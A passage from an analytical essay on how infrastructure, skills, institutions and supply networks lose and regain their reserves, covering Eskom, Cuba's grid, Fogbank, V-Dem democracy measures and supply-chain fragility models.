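The recovery took about three years. The national treasury promised R254 billion of debt relief in 2023, and Eskom started a programme of repairs. Average unplanned outages fell from 16,167 to 9,092 megawatts (MW), according to SAnews' *Eskom turns to sustaining gains* (2026). The current run without load shedding began on 16 May 2025, according to SAnews' *Eskom continues sustained generation recovery* (2026). SAnews' *Eskom surpasses 560 days without load shedding* (2026) reported that by 30 November 2026 the run had passed 560 days, availability had reached 68%, the highest in six years, and Eskom had about 6,600 MW more than it needed to meet demand.

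These are Eskom's own figures, relayed by the government's news service, but a year and a half without load shedding would be hard to fake. Repairs were part of the reason, but households and firms had also installed more than 5,000 MW of rooftop solar panels, which reduced demand on Eskom. Availability is still well below its 2010 level, and 102,551 customers still face local cuts where illegal connections overload the network. That number is down from about 1.69 million, and Eskom plans to end the cuts by 2027, according to SAnews' *Eskom makes strides towards ending load reduction* (2026). Johannesburg's dry taps show that one system can recover while another in the same country gets worse.

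#### Cuba

Cuba's whole grid went down on 18 October 2024 after its largest power plant failed. The country's plants were dilapidated and the crisis had been years in the making, according to OPB's *Cuba's power grid collapses again. Why does this keep happening?* (2024). Fuel was also running short, as Venezuela's oil shipments had fallen from just over 100,000 barrels a day to about half that, according to the University of Navarra's *Apagones en Cuba*. By September 2025 the country had suffered five nationwide blackouts in less than a year, according to elTOQUE's *Cuban Power Grid Collapses Again*. The government had put a third of its investment into energy by May 2025, probably much of it into new solar parks, yet in June Cuba produced less power than a year earlier.

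The United States then blocked most of Cuba's fuel supply in January 2026. Cuba produces barely 40% of the fuel it needs, and its grid collapsed three times in March. The last collapse began when one generating unit at the Nuevitas plant failed and set off a cascade among the other machines, according to the Associated Press' *Cuba's power grid collapses leaving it without electricity for the 3rd time* (2026). Operators of a healthy grid keep enough capacity in reserve to lose their largest unit without a blackout, so this collapse clearly illustrates how a modest trigger can bring down a weakened system.

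On 18 September 2026 a transmission failure in western Cuba brought down the grid again, for at least the sixth time since January (Rodriguez, *Cuba hit with another blackout*, 2026). The Jamaica Observer counted it as the seventh collapse of the year (*Cuba hit with seventh major blackout of the year*, 2026). Even when the grid is running, Cubans regularly endure cuts of more than 30 hours. For the evening of 26 October, the state utility forecast 1,030 MW of supply against 2,900 MW of demand (Rojas, *Electricity Supply in Cuba to Cover Less Than 36% of Peak Demand*, 2026). On 23 November another generating unit, in Santiago de Cuba, shut down in an emergency (Garcia, *Cuba Faces Increased Power Outages with Another Generator Out of Service*, 2026).

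Only part of this appears to be erosion. Dominguez (2026) reports in *Cuban Government Boasts About Electrical Improvements Despite Over 1,200 MW Remaining Idle* that more than 1,200 MW of working capacity stood idle in September for lack of fuel. If the same amount was idle in late October, lack of fuel would account for about two-thirds of that evening's 1,870 MW shortfall, and broken or missing plant for the rest. The split is rough, partly because the blockade also keeps out spare parts. But the five earlier blackouts show that the grid was already fragile before the blockade made things much worse.

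Operators can usually restart Cuba's grid within days, but the power shortage behind the collapses has proved much harder to end. Eskom had domestic coal, a solvent treasury and suppliers willing to sell it parts, and Cuba currently lacks all three. Eskom also used load shedding early enough to avoid losing the whole network. Cuba's operators ration power too, but they have too little in reserve to absorb a sudden fault.

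### Skills that disappeared

Engineers can repair a power station only if they know how it works. Some of that knowledge is tacit: people use it but cannot write it all down, as with a welder's sense of when the metal is hot enough. Tacit knowledge disappears when the people who have it leave without training anyone, and an inventory of equipment will not show the loss.

Around 2000, the US nuclear weapons programme discovered that it had lost the skills to make a secret material code-named Fogbank. The material was part of the W76, an ageing warhead that the programme wanted to refurbish. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had stopped making Fogbank in 1989. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

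Engineers built a new plant and followed the old method for making Fogbank as well as they could, but the product failed its tests. They eventually found that modern suppliers cleaned one ingredient more thoroughly than earlier suppliers had, which removed a substance that left a necessary impurity in the finished material. The original makers had never known that the impurity mattered, so interviewing them would not have revealed it. By 2008 the agency was producing Fogbank again and its engineers understood the process better than its inventors had, but the agency had spent $69 million on the problem and delayed the refurbishment by at least a year.

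The British navy lost its cure for scurvy in the 1860s without realising it. Lemon juice had nearly eliminated the disease among its sailors by the early nineteenth century, though nobody knew why it worked. The navy then switched to West Indian limes, whose juice contains far less vitamin C. Steamships had by then shortened voyages so much that few crews were at risk, so the mistake stayed hidden until scurvy struck an Arctic expedition in 1875. Researchers identified the vitamin only around 1930.

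Whole industries can get out of practice too. France's state-owned utility, EDF, began building a reactor at Flamanville in 2007, more than fifteen years after work had started on the last one. EDF expected to finish in 2012 but did not connect the reactor to the grid until December 2024. In a 2019 review, the industrialist Jean-Martin Folz listed a widespread loss of skills among the causes. Nuclear safety rules had also become stricter and the design was new, so it is hard to say how much of the twelve-year delay was due to lost skills.

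### Does a skill need a large population?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) proposed a general explanation for lost skills in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. In his model, each member of a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Copies usually fall short by an amount α, which is larger for difficult skills. Results also vary from learner to learner, by an amount that depends on β, and occasionally a lucky or gifted learner outdoes the teacher. With *N* learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

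change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.577 is a constant that comes from the assumed distribution of copying results. A larger population has more chances of producing an exceptional copy for the next generation to learn from. Average skill therefore falls if the population is smaller than

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α is three times β, a dozen people can sustain the skill. If α is eight times β, it takes about 1,700 people, so the skill improves from one generation to the next in a population of 4,000 but slowly declines in a population of 1,000. The decline stops once people settle for a version simple enough to copy reliably.

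Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there. They had only about two dozen kinds of tool. They did not make bone tools or eat scaly fish, although archaeologists have found that their ancestors did both. Henrich argued that isolation had left too few learners to sustain the harder skills.

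Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) rejected this explanation in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argued that the model links population to skill only under implausible conditions, such as everyone learning from the single best expert. In small societies, children often learn from their parents. If all of them did so, skill would change by −α + 0.577β each generation, regardless of population size. They also argued that evidence from archaeology and living hunter-gatherers conflicts with the model's predictions. Tasmanians may have chosen to stop fishing because they could get more food with less effort in other ways.

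The criticism of the Tasmanian case is strong, because nobody has a good estimate of the island's past population or knows why people stopped fishing. The theoretical criticism is weaker in its extreme form. If people learned only from their parents, every difficult skill would decay in every society, however large, so learners must sometimes seek out better teachers. Some evidence also supports Henrich. Kline and Boyd (2010) compared ten island societies in Oceania and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools. In an experiment by Derex and colleagues (2013), larger groups of players in a computer game were better at preserving a complicated design. Population size probably matters for some skills but does not explain skill loss in general.

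The formula should be applied to the number of people who learn a particular skill from one another, not to today's population of more than eight billion. For Fogbank, that number was tiny. Modern specialists can compensate with written records, measurements and experiments, none of which the model includes.

### How often people recover what was lost

Nobody keeps a register of neglected systems and forgotten skills, so there is no reliable estimate of how often they are recovered. In most of the cases here, people reversed the loss once they made a serious effort. Eskom restored much of its generating capacity in about three years, and the makers of Fogbank needed less than a decade. The cure for scurvy took longer because doctors first had to discover that they had lost it. Cuba's grid has not recovered. The Tasmanians did not resume fishing in the thousands of years before Europeans came,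 though they may not have wanted to.

This sample probably makes recovery look more common than it is. People write histories of materials they learned to make again, but a technique that nobody has needed since may be lost without anyone knowing. The successful recoveries also relied on help from outside the damaged system. Eskom had treasury support, and the weapons engineers had money and modern laboratories. Survivors of a worldwide failure might have no such help, so these cases cannot show how well they would recover.

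## Institutions: what decay means and whether it is happening

The recoveries at Eskom and in the Fogbank programme depended on working institutions, the lasting rules and organisations through which a society governs itself. Institutions can lose reserves too, but their decline is harder to measure than a bridge's, partly because writers use "decay" for at least four different processes, and a country can suffer from one without the others.

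### Rules that fall behind

The political scientist Jacob Hacker calls it "drift" when a rule stays the same but its effects change because circumstances have changed. Kathleen Thelen and other scholars have since treated drift as one of the main ways institutions change gradually. For example, Congress set the US federal petrol tax, which pays for highways, at 18.4 cents a gallon in 1993 and had not changed the rate by 2025. By then, inflation had removed more than half of the tax's value without Congress having to vote for a cut. Hacker stresses that drift is often political, because people who like the result only have to block an update, which is usually easier than passing a new law.

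The petrol tax is also a hard case, because the roads did not decline with it. Congress has repeatedly topped up the highway fund from general taxation since 2008, and Duranton and colleagues found that the interstates had improved. Drift can even strengthen a government. After Britain froze its income-tax thresholds in 2021, inflation pushed more people's pay above them, and the treasury collected more. An outdated rule is therefore a reason to check whether the function it serves has weakened, but it doesn't prove that it has.

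### Too many interest groups

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson argued that stable societies slowly accumulate cartels, trade associations and other interest groups, whose lobbying makes the economy less efficient and slower to adapt, an effect often called sclerosis. The groups form slowly because each possible member would rather let others do the organising, but once they exist they rarely disband.

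Each group bears only a small part of the harm it does. If its members earn a share *s* of national income, they bear roughly that share of any loss to the whole economy, so they come out ahead from a privilege whenever

gain to the group > *s* × loss to the whole economy

A group with 1% of national income would profit from a subsidy worth $1 million to its members even if the subsidy cost the economy $99 million. A union federation whose members earn a third of national income would lose from the same subsidy if it cost the economy more than $3 million. Olson expected such large, "encompassing" organisations to do less damage.

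Olson's best-known evidence was that West Germany and Japan grew quickly after defeat and occupation had removed their interest groups, while Britain kept its groups and grew more slowly. But economies often grow quickly while they rebuild, whatever happens to their lobbies. Britain after 1979 is also hard for the theory to explain. Margaret Thatcher's governments greatly weakened the unions without a war or a revolution, so voters can sometimes remove lobbies' privileges, even if lobbies may accumulate in quiet times.

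### Rigidity and capture

Olson's groups can slow an economy even if every official is honest. Francis Fukuyama, in *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014), focuses more on the quality of the state. He describes two sources of decay. Institutions become rigid, so officials keep to routines that no longer suit conditions, and powerful insiders capture institutions to benefit relatives, friends or donors.

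One of Fukuyama's main examples of decay is the US Forest Service, once a model of professional administration. Congress, the courts and interest groups gave it conflicting duties over the twentieth century, and it lost much of its independence. It also spent decades putting out small fires, which let dead wood build up and feed larger ones. It is hard to say whether this history shows decay, because the homeowners and environmentalists who gained a say over the forests could call it democratic accountability. Capture by outside interests is easier to identify when officials break their own rules to favour someone.

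### Democratic backsliding

*Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) defines democratic backsliding as the gradual, piecemeal erosion of democracy under elected governments. Elected leaders usually do this by weakening the courts, legislature and media that could restrain the government. Viktor Orbán's government did so step by step in Hungary after 2010, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). Nord and colleagues work with V-Dem, a research project that scores countries on many aspects of democracy.

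It isn't always obvious which changes count as institutional decay. Mexico's governing party introduced popular elections for judges. Although this gives voters more to decide, Nord and colleagues treat it as backsliding because it politicised the courts. A court that depends on the governing party's voters may be less willing to overrule that party.

### Why democracy and capacity can part ways

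State capacity is a government's ability to do what it decides to do, such as collect taxes or supply water. Democracy concerns how people choose their rulers and what limits those rulers face. A government can therefore escape those limits and still run the country effectively.

El Salvador became less democratic under President Nayib Bukele. Nord and colleagues report mass incarceration, the replacement of senior judges and the end of presidential term limits, and V-Dem's liberal democracy score for the country, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.375. Over the same years, the state broke the power of the gangs, and homicides fell by more than 90% between 2019 and 2024, according to official figures. By contrast, V-Dem still classes South Africa as a democracy, but Johannesburg cannot keep its water supply running.

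A state that loses democracy may still lose capacity later. Courts, a free press and elections that the government can lose are reserves in the sense used here. People hardly notice them under competent and honest rulers, but need them to expose a failure or remove a bad leader. A leader who replaces experts with loyalists also leaves the state with less skill for the next emergency. The effects of these losses are delayed, so it is important to measure democracy directly.

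### What V-Dem reports

V-Dem's main measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, combines measures of free and fair elections, civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the executive. The size of the global decline depends heavily on how researchers average the countries' scores.

| Method of averaging | Peak | Fall from peak by 2025 | How far back the 2025 level goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country counts equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
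| Weighted by population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| Weighted by size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | more than 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

Weighting countries equally is best for measuring how common institutional decline is among countries, since India and Timor-Leste each count once. Weighting by population shows how many people it affects. Nord and colleagues prefer population weights because they do not think gains in small countries make up for losses in large ones.

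They also count 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic, up from 12 in 2005, and 18 that are becoming more democratic, down from 27. A country must move by at least 0.1 on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy to be counted in either group. Cambodia's score fell that far over a decade of small yearly declines, each of which would have been easy to overlook.

Counts of democracies, and of the people living in them, are more sensitive to how borderline countries are classified. Our World in Data reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, but most of that drop comes from reclassifying India, which has 1.4 billion people. V-Dem counts 87 democracies but acknowledges that measurement error means the true number could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

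The United States contributed much of the latest fall. Its score for legislative checks on the president dropped from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025 alone, and Hungary under Orbán took more than four years to decline as much overall as the United States did that year. V-Dem's experts rate elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still reflected the free and fair election of 2024. A fall this fast is closer to a sudden shock than to erosion over decades.

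### How experts produce the scores

More than 4,200 scholars and other country experts supply V-Dem's ratings. They answer narrow questions, such as how free and fair a particular election was, by choosing from a set of described levels. According to Little and Meng's *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, five to ten experts typically answer each question for a given country and year. The standard deviation of their answers is usually 20% to 25% of the scale, or nearly one level on a five-level question.

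A statistical model combines the experts' answers. It adjusts for experts who are stricter or more lenient than others, gives less weight to those whose ratings move in the opposite direction from their colleagues', and produces wider uncertainty ranges where experts disagree. V-Dem builds its electoral index from five components. Two are largely factual: the share of citizens with the vote and whether officials are elected. The other three, which cover clean elections, freedom of expression and freedom of association, come from expert ratings.

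The electoral index is the average of two calculations, one that adds its five components and one that multiplies them. Suppose, for simplicity, that the components have equal weight, and that a country scores 1 on four of them and 0.5 on freedom of expression. The additive part is 0.9, the multiplicative part is 0.5, and the index is 0.7. Multiplication reflects the idea that good elections cannot make up for a silenced press, but it also means that one badly rated component can lower the index substantially.

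### Do the experts see a decline that isn't there?

Little and Meng looked for global backsliding using measures that require little judgement, with data that mostly end in 2020 or 2021. They reasoned that ruling parties would lose fewer elections if leaders were dismantling democracy. But ruling parties have lost at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit in 234 cases and made 60 serious attempts to evade it, with no clear trend over time. Governments jailed more journalists after 2000, but murders of journalists fell after about 2008.

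They suggest that experts may have become more pessimistic as news coverage of backsliding increased. In their model,

change in average score = real change + change in the experts' shared bias

V-Dem's statistical model can correct for one expert who rates strictly, but a change that affects all the experts at once is much harder to detect. The uncertainty ranges do not solve this problem, because they reflect disagreement among experts, and experts who share a bias may agree.

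Knutsen, Marquardt and other V-Dem researchers dispute this explanation in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They argue that narrow questions and fixed descriptions leave little room for a general mood to influence ratings. Most of the experts also have detailed knowledge of the country they rate, so they should notice if it is an exception to a global trend. Since 2020, V-Dem has asked new experts who rate recent years to rate selected dates as far back as 1900 too, which gives them a longer frame of reference. The researchers found no sign of growing pessimism in their tests, but they concede that their model would probably not detect a change if all of a country's experts became stricter together.

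They also object that Little and Meng measured the wrong thing. Leaders now tend to weaken courts, media and civil society instead of stuffing ballot boxes, so a measure centred on election results would miss much of the damage. The time span also matters, because single-year changes in V-Dem's electoral index show no clear global trend, but between 2012 and 2022 the index fell clearly in 32 countries and rose clearly in 11.

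Little and Meng, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, reply that none of their critics disputes the finding about electoral competition. If leaders have weakened their opponents' rights, their failure to stay in power longer needs an explanation. Perhaps few leaders are trying to subvert democracy, or perhaps many are and voters punish them. Little and Meng add that the tests of expert bias are useful but do not check for the kind of bias they have in mind, a shift shared across experts.

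Regular changes of government are weak evidence about the condition of safeguards such as the courts and the press. Little and Meng are right to ask for more factual data on the safeguards themselves, such as records of attacks on judicial independence. A guide from the research network Democratic Erosion (2024) likewise recommends using records of specific events to study how erosion and resistance happen in practice.

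Shared pessimism among experts could account for much of the decline in the average country, but not for the largest national declines. On a five-level question rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one level is worth 0.25. By a rough calculation that ignores V-Dem's corrections, the fall of about 0.04 in the equal-weight average could appear if one rating in six dropped by a single level. Hungary's fall of 0.45 would require nearly every expert to lower their ratings by almost two levels on nearly every question.

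*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) reaches an intermediate conclusion. It uses observable facts to predict three well-known democracy indices and finds no change or at most a modest decline in the average level of democracy, beginning later than some of the original indices suggest. None of this earlier work covers the American decline of 2025, so it cannot show that V-Dem's latest figures overstate democratic decline.

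### Trust in parliaments and in the police

Survey data avoid expert bias, but they measure opinion instead of how institutions perform. Valgarðsson and colleagues (2025) analysed trust in six institutions using 50 survey projects in 143 countries (summarised in slides by Valgardsson, 2026). Across democracies, trust in parliament fell by about 8 percentage points between 1990 and 2019, and trust in government fell by about 7. Trust in the police rose by about 12 points and trust in the civil service by about 5, while trust in the legal system showed no clear trend.

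Trust in parliament fell in about 36 democracies and rose in only six: Denmark, Ecuador, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. In most of the others it fluctuated without a trend. The estimates depend on the method, and another technique gave an average fall of 18 points. A general feeling that everything is getting worse, like the illusion of moral decline, should also have lowered trust in the police, so it cannot easily explain why trust fell in parliament but not in the police.

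When a government needs people to leave their homes before a flood, trust in police and civil servants may matter more than trust in parliament. Trust in parliament matters more in a long emergency, when parliament may have to ask for higher taxes or restrict people's freedom for months. Lower trust is not always a loss, because people are right to distrust a corrupt parliament. Valgarðsson and colleagues still worry that a leader with autocratic aims could use trusted state agencies against distrusted representatives. Valgarðsson notes that people who distrust politics do not appear more supportive of autocracy when asked, though they may still vote for outsiders who attack the system.

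### Are states becoming less capable?

No series measures the reserves of the world's governments. The World Bank's government effectiveness indicator, among the most widely used measures of capacity, combines surveys with expert assessments. For most of the indicator's history, the bank has set the world average to zero every year, so it can show that one country has fallen behind others but not whether all of them are getting worse. Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman built a better historical measure from 21 indicators of how well states tax, administer and keep order, but its data end in 2015.

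More direct figures do not suggest a worldwide decline. Tax revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, averaged a record 34.1% of national income in 2024. The World Health Organization and UNICEF estimate that the share of the world's infants who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough fell from 86% in 2019 to 81% in 2021, then rose to 85% in 2024. Health services have therefore regained most of the coverage they lost in the pandemic. But these figures measure ordinary output, and under premise 2, reserves should not be inferred from output.

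V-Dem's experts report that public administration has become less rigorous and impartial in 21 of the 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic, which is some evidence of decline within those countries. These countries were selected because their democracy declined, so they are not a representative sample of the world. Nord and colleagues cite estimates that more than 300,000 federal employees left the US government in 2025. Whether this was erosion depends on what the remaining staff can do in an emergency, which the number of departures does not measure.

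### Official statistics as a hidden reserve

In a recession or an epidemic, central banks and health ministries rely on statistics agencies to tell them quickly how many people have lost their jobs or fallen ill. An agency can keep publishing its figures on schedule while their quality falls because fewer people answer its surveys.

The possible error from missing answers is

error = share who don't answer × (rate among those who answer − rate among those who don't)

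Suppose unemployment is 4% among people who answer a survey and 6% among those who don't. The survey then understates unemployment by 0.2 percentage points if 90% answer, 0.64 points if 68% answer, and 1.66 points if 17% answer. Agencies reduce the error by giving more weight to answers from types of people who rarely respond, but this works only to the extent that the people who answer resemble those of the same type who don't.

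Response rates to official labour surveys have fallen in the US and Britain. In the US survey used to calculate the unemployment rate, they fell from close to 90% in the early 2010s to a little under 70% in 2025. In Britain's Labour Force Survey, they fell from almost 50% to about 17% in 2023, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) temporarily stopped publishing its usual estimates from the survey. The ONS then hired more interviewers, and the response rate partly recovered. A 2025 review by Robert Devereux, a former senior civil servant, found that managers had been drawn to new and ambitious projects at the expense of core economic statistics. Ministers make a similar choice when they open new bridges instead of repairing old ones.

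American agencies also lost money and staff. By 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' budget was roughly a fifth smaller, after inflation, than in 2010. In 2025 the bureau stopped collecting consumer prices in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo because it lacked resources. By that summer, about a third of its estimates for missing prices relied on a less similar product or place, up from about a tenth in 2024. The Department of Education's statistics centre went from about 100 employees to a handful.

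Two other events of 2025 had different causes. President Trump put political pressure on the Bureau of Labor Statistics by dismissing its head after a weak jobs report and claiming, without evidence, that the figures were rigged. In the autumn, a government shutdown, which would have closed even a well-funded bureau, prevented the household survey. The United States therefore has no unemployment rate for October 2025, the first gap since the monthly series began in 1948.

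Poorer countries can lose statistics when a foreign donor withdraws support. The United States had long funded the Demographic and Health Surveys, which about 90 countries have used to track child deaths and other trends. The United States ended the programme in 2025 as it dismantled its foreign aid agency, and the Gates Foundation later paid to continue part of the work.

Falling survey response rates do not always mean that a government knows less. Denmark and other Nordic countries draw many of their statistics from tax and population registers, so they depend less on surveys. Britain and the United States could do more of this, but it takes years of investment and legal work. Until then, their statistics are a fairly clear case of erosion, which the agencies themselves have measured.

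### Institutions that recovered

Decline can also reverse. In Mauritius, the government censored the media and harassed journalists, and V-Dem reclassified the country as an autocracy in 2023. Voters replaced the government in 2024, and by 2025 Mauritius was a democracy again and its score on the liberal index had risen by 0.286. Poland's score rose by 0.228 after its 2023 election but remained below its 2015 level, because the new government struggled to undo some of its predecessor's changes. Zambia recovered after an election in 2021 and then slipped back.

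Nord and colleagues report that roughly 70% of the declines in the present global wave have reversed, but also that a democracy that starts to decline is more likely to break down than to survive, because 15 of the 28 democracies on their current list of decliners have become autocracies. These figures are compatible, since a country can lose its democracy and later regain it. But the current list is not a reliable way to estimate the odds of survival, because it leaves out countries that have already recovered and includes eight whose decline V-Dem identified only in the last two years. Most reversals come around the end of the first electoral cycle, so elections early in a decline seem to matter a great deal.

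Governments have also rebuilt their capacity after insiders captured them. In the nineteenth-century United States, winning parties handed out federal jobs to their supporters. A disappointed office-seeker's assassination of President James Garfield in 1881 helped prompt Congress to pass the Pendleton Act of 1883, which required competitive examinations for some posts. The act covered only about a tenth of federal jobs at first, but presidents and Congress extended it to most of them over the next half-century. Fukuyama treats this as a major case of reform. It shows that insiders can lose control of a state without a war or a collapse.

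### How widespread the decay is

The best evidence of a worldwide trend is that trust in parliaments and governments fell in the average democracy up to 2019. But it did not fall in most individual countries, and trust in the police and civil service rose, so there was no general loss of confidence in the state. V-Dem's democracy scores have fallen worldwide, but it is not certain that democracy itself has. The drop in the average country's score is small enough for bias in the experts' ratings to matter. The population-weighted average has dropped much more, but that drop depends on a few big countries, above all India and the United States.

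Premise 1 is better supported for particular countries than for the world as a whole. Hungary and El Salvador lost much of their democracy, and Britain and the United States let the quality of important statistics decline. Nobody has shown that state capacity is falling worldwide, but the available data are too poor to show that its reserves are holding up. Drift, sclerosis and capture have no accepted global measure, so claims that they are increasing everywhere rest on selected cases.

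## Supply diversity and the risk of shared failure

A supplier that a buyer could turn to but doesn't currently need is a reserve. Buyers can lose such reserves without missing a delivery, for instance when two suppliers merge, so premise 1 could hold for supply even while the shops are full. To test it, we need to distinguish how many suppliers there are, how independent they are, and how easily buyers can substitute other goods. Four bakeries that all buy flour from the same mill are not independent, because a fire at the mill would stop them all. The harm would then depend on whether people can eat rice or potatoes until the mill reopens.

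### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If five bakeries each sell a fifth of a town's bread, H is 5 × 0.2², or 0.2. If one bakery sells 80% and the other four sell 5% each, H is 0.8² + 4 × 0.05², or 0.65. A monopoly scores 1. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score, which is 5 for the equal bakeries and about 1.5 for the unequal ones.

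The index depends on what the analyst counts as one supplier. Ten mines with equal output and different owners give an index of 0.1 by owner. If all ten are in the same country, the index by country is 1, and that country's government could halt their exports with one order. The index also leaves out substitution, spare capacity and what the suppliers themselves depend on.

### The pigment factory

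In March 2011, carmakers discovered that their separate paint suppliers all bought Xirallic, a pigment that makes metallic paint glitter, from one factory in Onahama, Japan, owned by the German company Merck KGaA. According to the Government of Japan, the earthquake of 11 March damaged equipment there and interrupted the water supply. CHEManager's *Automakers Face Paint Shortage After Japan Quake* (2011) reported that no other factory in the world made the pigment, which Chrysler, Toyota, General Motors and Ford all used. Carmakers restricted orders for certain shades of black and red. The Herfindahl index for the pigment was 1, even though the index for paint would have been only 0.25 with four paint companies of equal size.

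The damage was limited. Merck began repairs on 4 April and expected regular output in June, according to Coatings World's *Merck restarts operations at Onahama production site for automotive coatings* (2011). Sheffi and Lynn point out in *Systemic Supply Chain Risk* (2014) that customers could still buy a car, though perhaps not an Audi in their preferred shade of black. Sheffi and Lynn defined a systemic disruption as a widespread, sustained shortage of something with no substitute, and doubted that the world had ever experienced one.

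Sheffi and Lynn nevertheless think that carmakers have become less independent of one another. In the late 1920s, Ford made all its cars' components at a single complex, River Rouge, so a rival's bankruptcy would not have stopped its production. In November 2008, Ford's chief executive warned the US Senate that a competitor's bankruptcy could stop Ford's production within days, because American carmakers had more than 90% of their suppliers in common. When fire destroyed a valve plant in 1997, Toyota's Japanese factories stopped, but other carmakers were unaffected and helped it recover. But when an earthquake closed a Japanese plant that made $1.50 piston rings in 2007, Toyota, Nissan, Honda and the maker of Subaru all had to halt production. These two accidents don't establish a trend, and a disaster at River Rouge could also have stopped most of Ford.

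Shared sources are hard to find because suppliers often keep their own sources secret, partly so that customers can't bypass them. Three days after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, General Motors had identified 390 parts at risk, and eleven weeks later it had identified 5,850. *Networks and Economic Fragility* (Elliott and Golub, 2022) reports that Toyota has since traced its supplies through ten levels and identified 400,000 items. Manheim cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing which found that 12% to 13% of firms' direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers one level up.

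This is good evidence for premise 2, because a firm can't easily notice the loss of an alternative it has never been able to see. But hidden dependence did not lead to disaster in these cases. General Motors' staff found enough alternatives to keep production almost unaffected, and Toyota's map seems to have helped the company during the pandemic.

### A hundred ladders

The image of a hundred ladders leaning against a wall comes from Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (2019). Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of tying the ladders together. Suppose each untied ladder has a 10% chance of falling in a storm, whatever happens to the others. On average ten fall, and the chance that all hundred fall is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Now suppose tying them together cuts each ladder's chance of falling to 1%, but makes them all fall together or not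 at all. The average number of falls drops from ten to one, but the chance of losing every ladder rises from almost zero to 1%.

If the harm is proportional to the number of ladders that fall, tying them together reduces it by nine-tenths. Tying them is worse only if losing all hundred at once is more than a thousand times as bad as losing one. That might be true, because people whose ladders have fallen can borrow a neighbour's only if it is still standing.

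Experience is a poor guide here, as it was with the shuttle's safe launches, because the tied ladders would usually survive dozens of storms before they fell. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam likewise argue that systems prone to rare extreme events can look more stable than others because they have fewer small fluctuations.

### How a supply network can fail

The tied ladders are assumed to fall together, but *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022) shows that production can collapse across a network even when each link breaks independently.

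In a simplified version of their model, every good needs two specially made inputs, and each input has two possible suppliers. The link between a firm and each supplier works with probability *x*. It might fail because of a strike, a lost shipment or a misunderstanding about the order. Each supplier needs two such inputs of its own, and so on through many tiers, down to goods that need no specially made inputs.

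Let *r* be the share of firms able to produce. A supplier delivers only if it can produce and the link to it works, which has probability *xr*. Both suppliers of an input let the firm down with probability (1 − xr)², so the firm obtains that input with probability 1 − (1 − xr)². Since it needs both inputs,

r = (1 − (1 − xr)²)²

In a very deep network, *r* settles at the largest solution of this equation. To find *r* in a shallower network, we can start with *r* = 1 for the simplest goods and apply the right-hand side once for each tier.

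| Strength of each link, *x* | Firms able to produce after 5 tiers | After 10 tiers | After unlimited tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.85 | 90% | 87% | 86% |
| 0.84 | 87% | 83% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 74% | 42% | 0% |

We can find the edge by substituting *q* for *xr*, which gives x = 1 ÷ (q(2 − q)²). The smallest *x* for which this equation has a solution is 27/32, or 0.844, at q = 2/3, where 64/81 of firms, or 79%, can produce. If links are any weaker, each tier is less reliable than the one supplying it, and the decline continues until no firm can produce. Elliott and colleagues call this edge a precipice.

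The sudden drop occurs only if each firm needs at least two specially made inputs. If each firm needed only one, *r* would be (2x − 1) ÷ x², which falls smoothly to zero as *x* drops to 0.5. There would also be no sudden drop if firms could buy from any working supplier. At x = 0.84, about 95% of firms could then still produce. A third possible supplier for each input would lower the value of *x* at which the sudden drop occurs to about 0.65, provided that its link failed independently of the others.

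How sharply production falls also depends on the number of tiers in the supply chain. At *x* = 0.84, production would die out only after several dozen tiers. Ford has up to ten tiers of suppliers between itself and its raw materials, according to *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*. With ten tiers, production would decline steeply as *x* fell instead of collapsing at a threshold, but a fall from 0.85 to 0.80 would still halve the number of firms able to produce.

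Erosion could bring a supply network close to collapse. Elliott and colleagues mention a decline in the institutions that uphold contracts and a growing backlog in commercial courts, either of which would make every link slightly less reliable. Suppose link reliability, *x*, fell from 0.95 to 0.85 over thirty years in a very deep network. The share of firms able to produce would fall from 99% to 86%, which people would notice but might blame on many separate problems. If *x* then fell by one more percentage point, production would stop. Elliott and colleagues cite evidence that the former Soviet Union suffered a large shock to its supply links when it moved to a market economy, but that change was sudden rather than gradual.

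#### Why firms may end up near the edge

A planner in charge of the whole network would keep it well away from the edge, because near the edge a small improvement in the links produces a large gain in output. Individual firms spend too little on that improvement, because much of the benefit goes to their customers and to their customers' customers. If *x* is 0.85 everywhere and one firm strengthens its own links to 0.86, its chance of being able to produce rises by 0.8 percentage points. If every firm did the same, the share able to produce would rise by 3.8 points.

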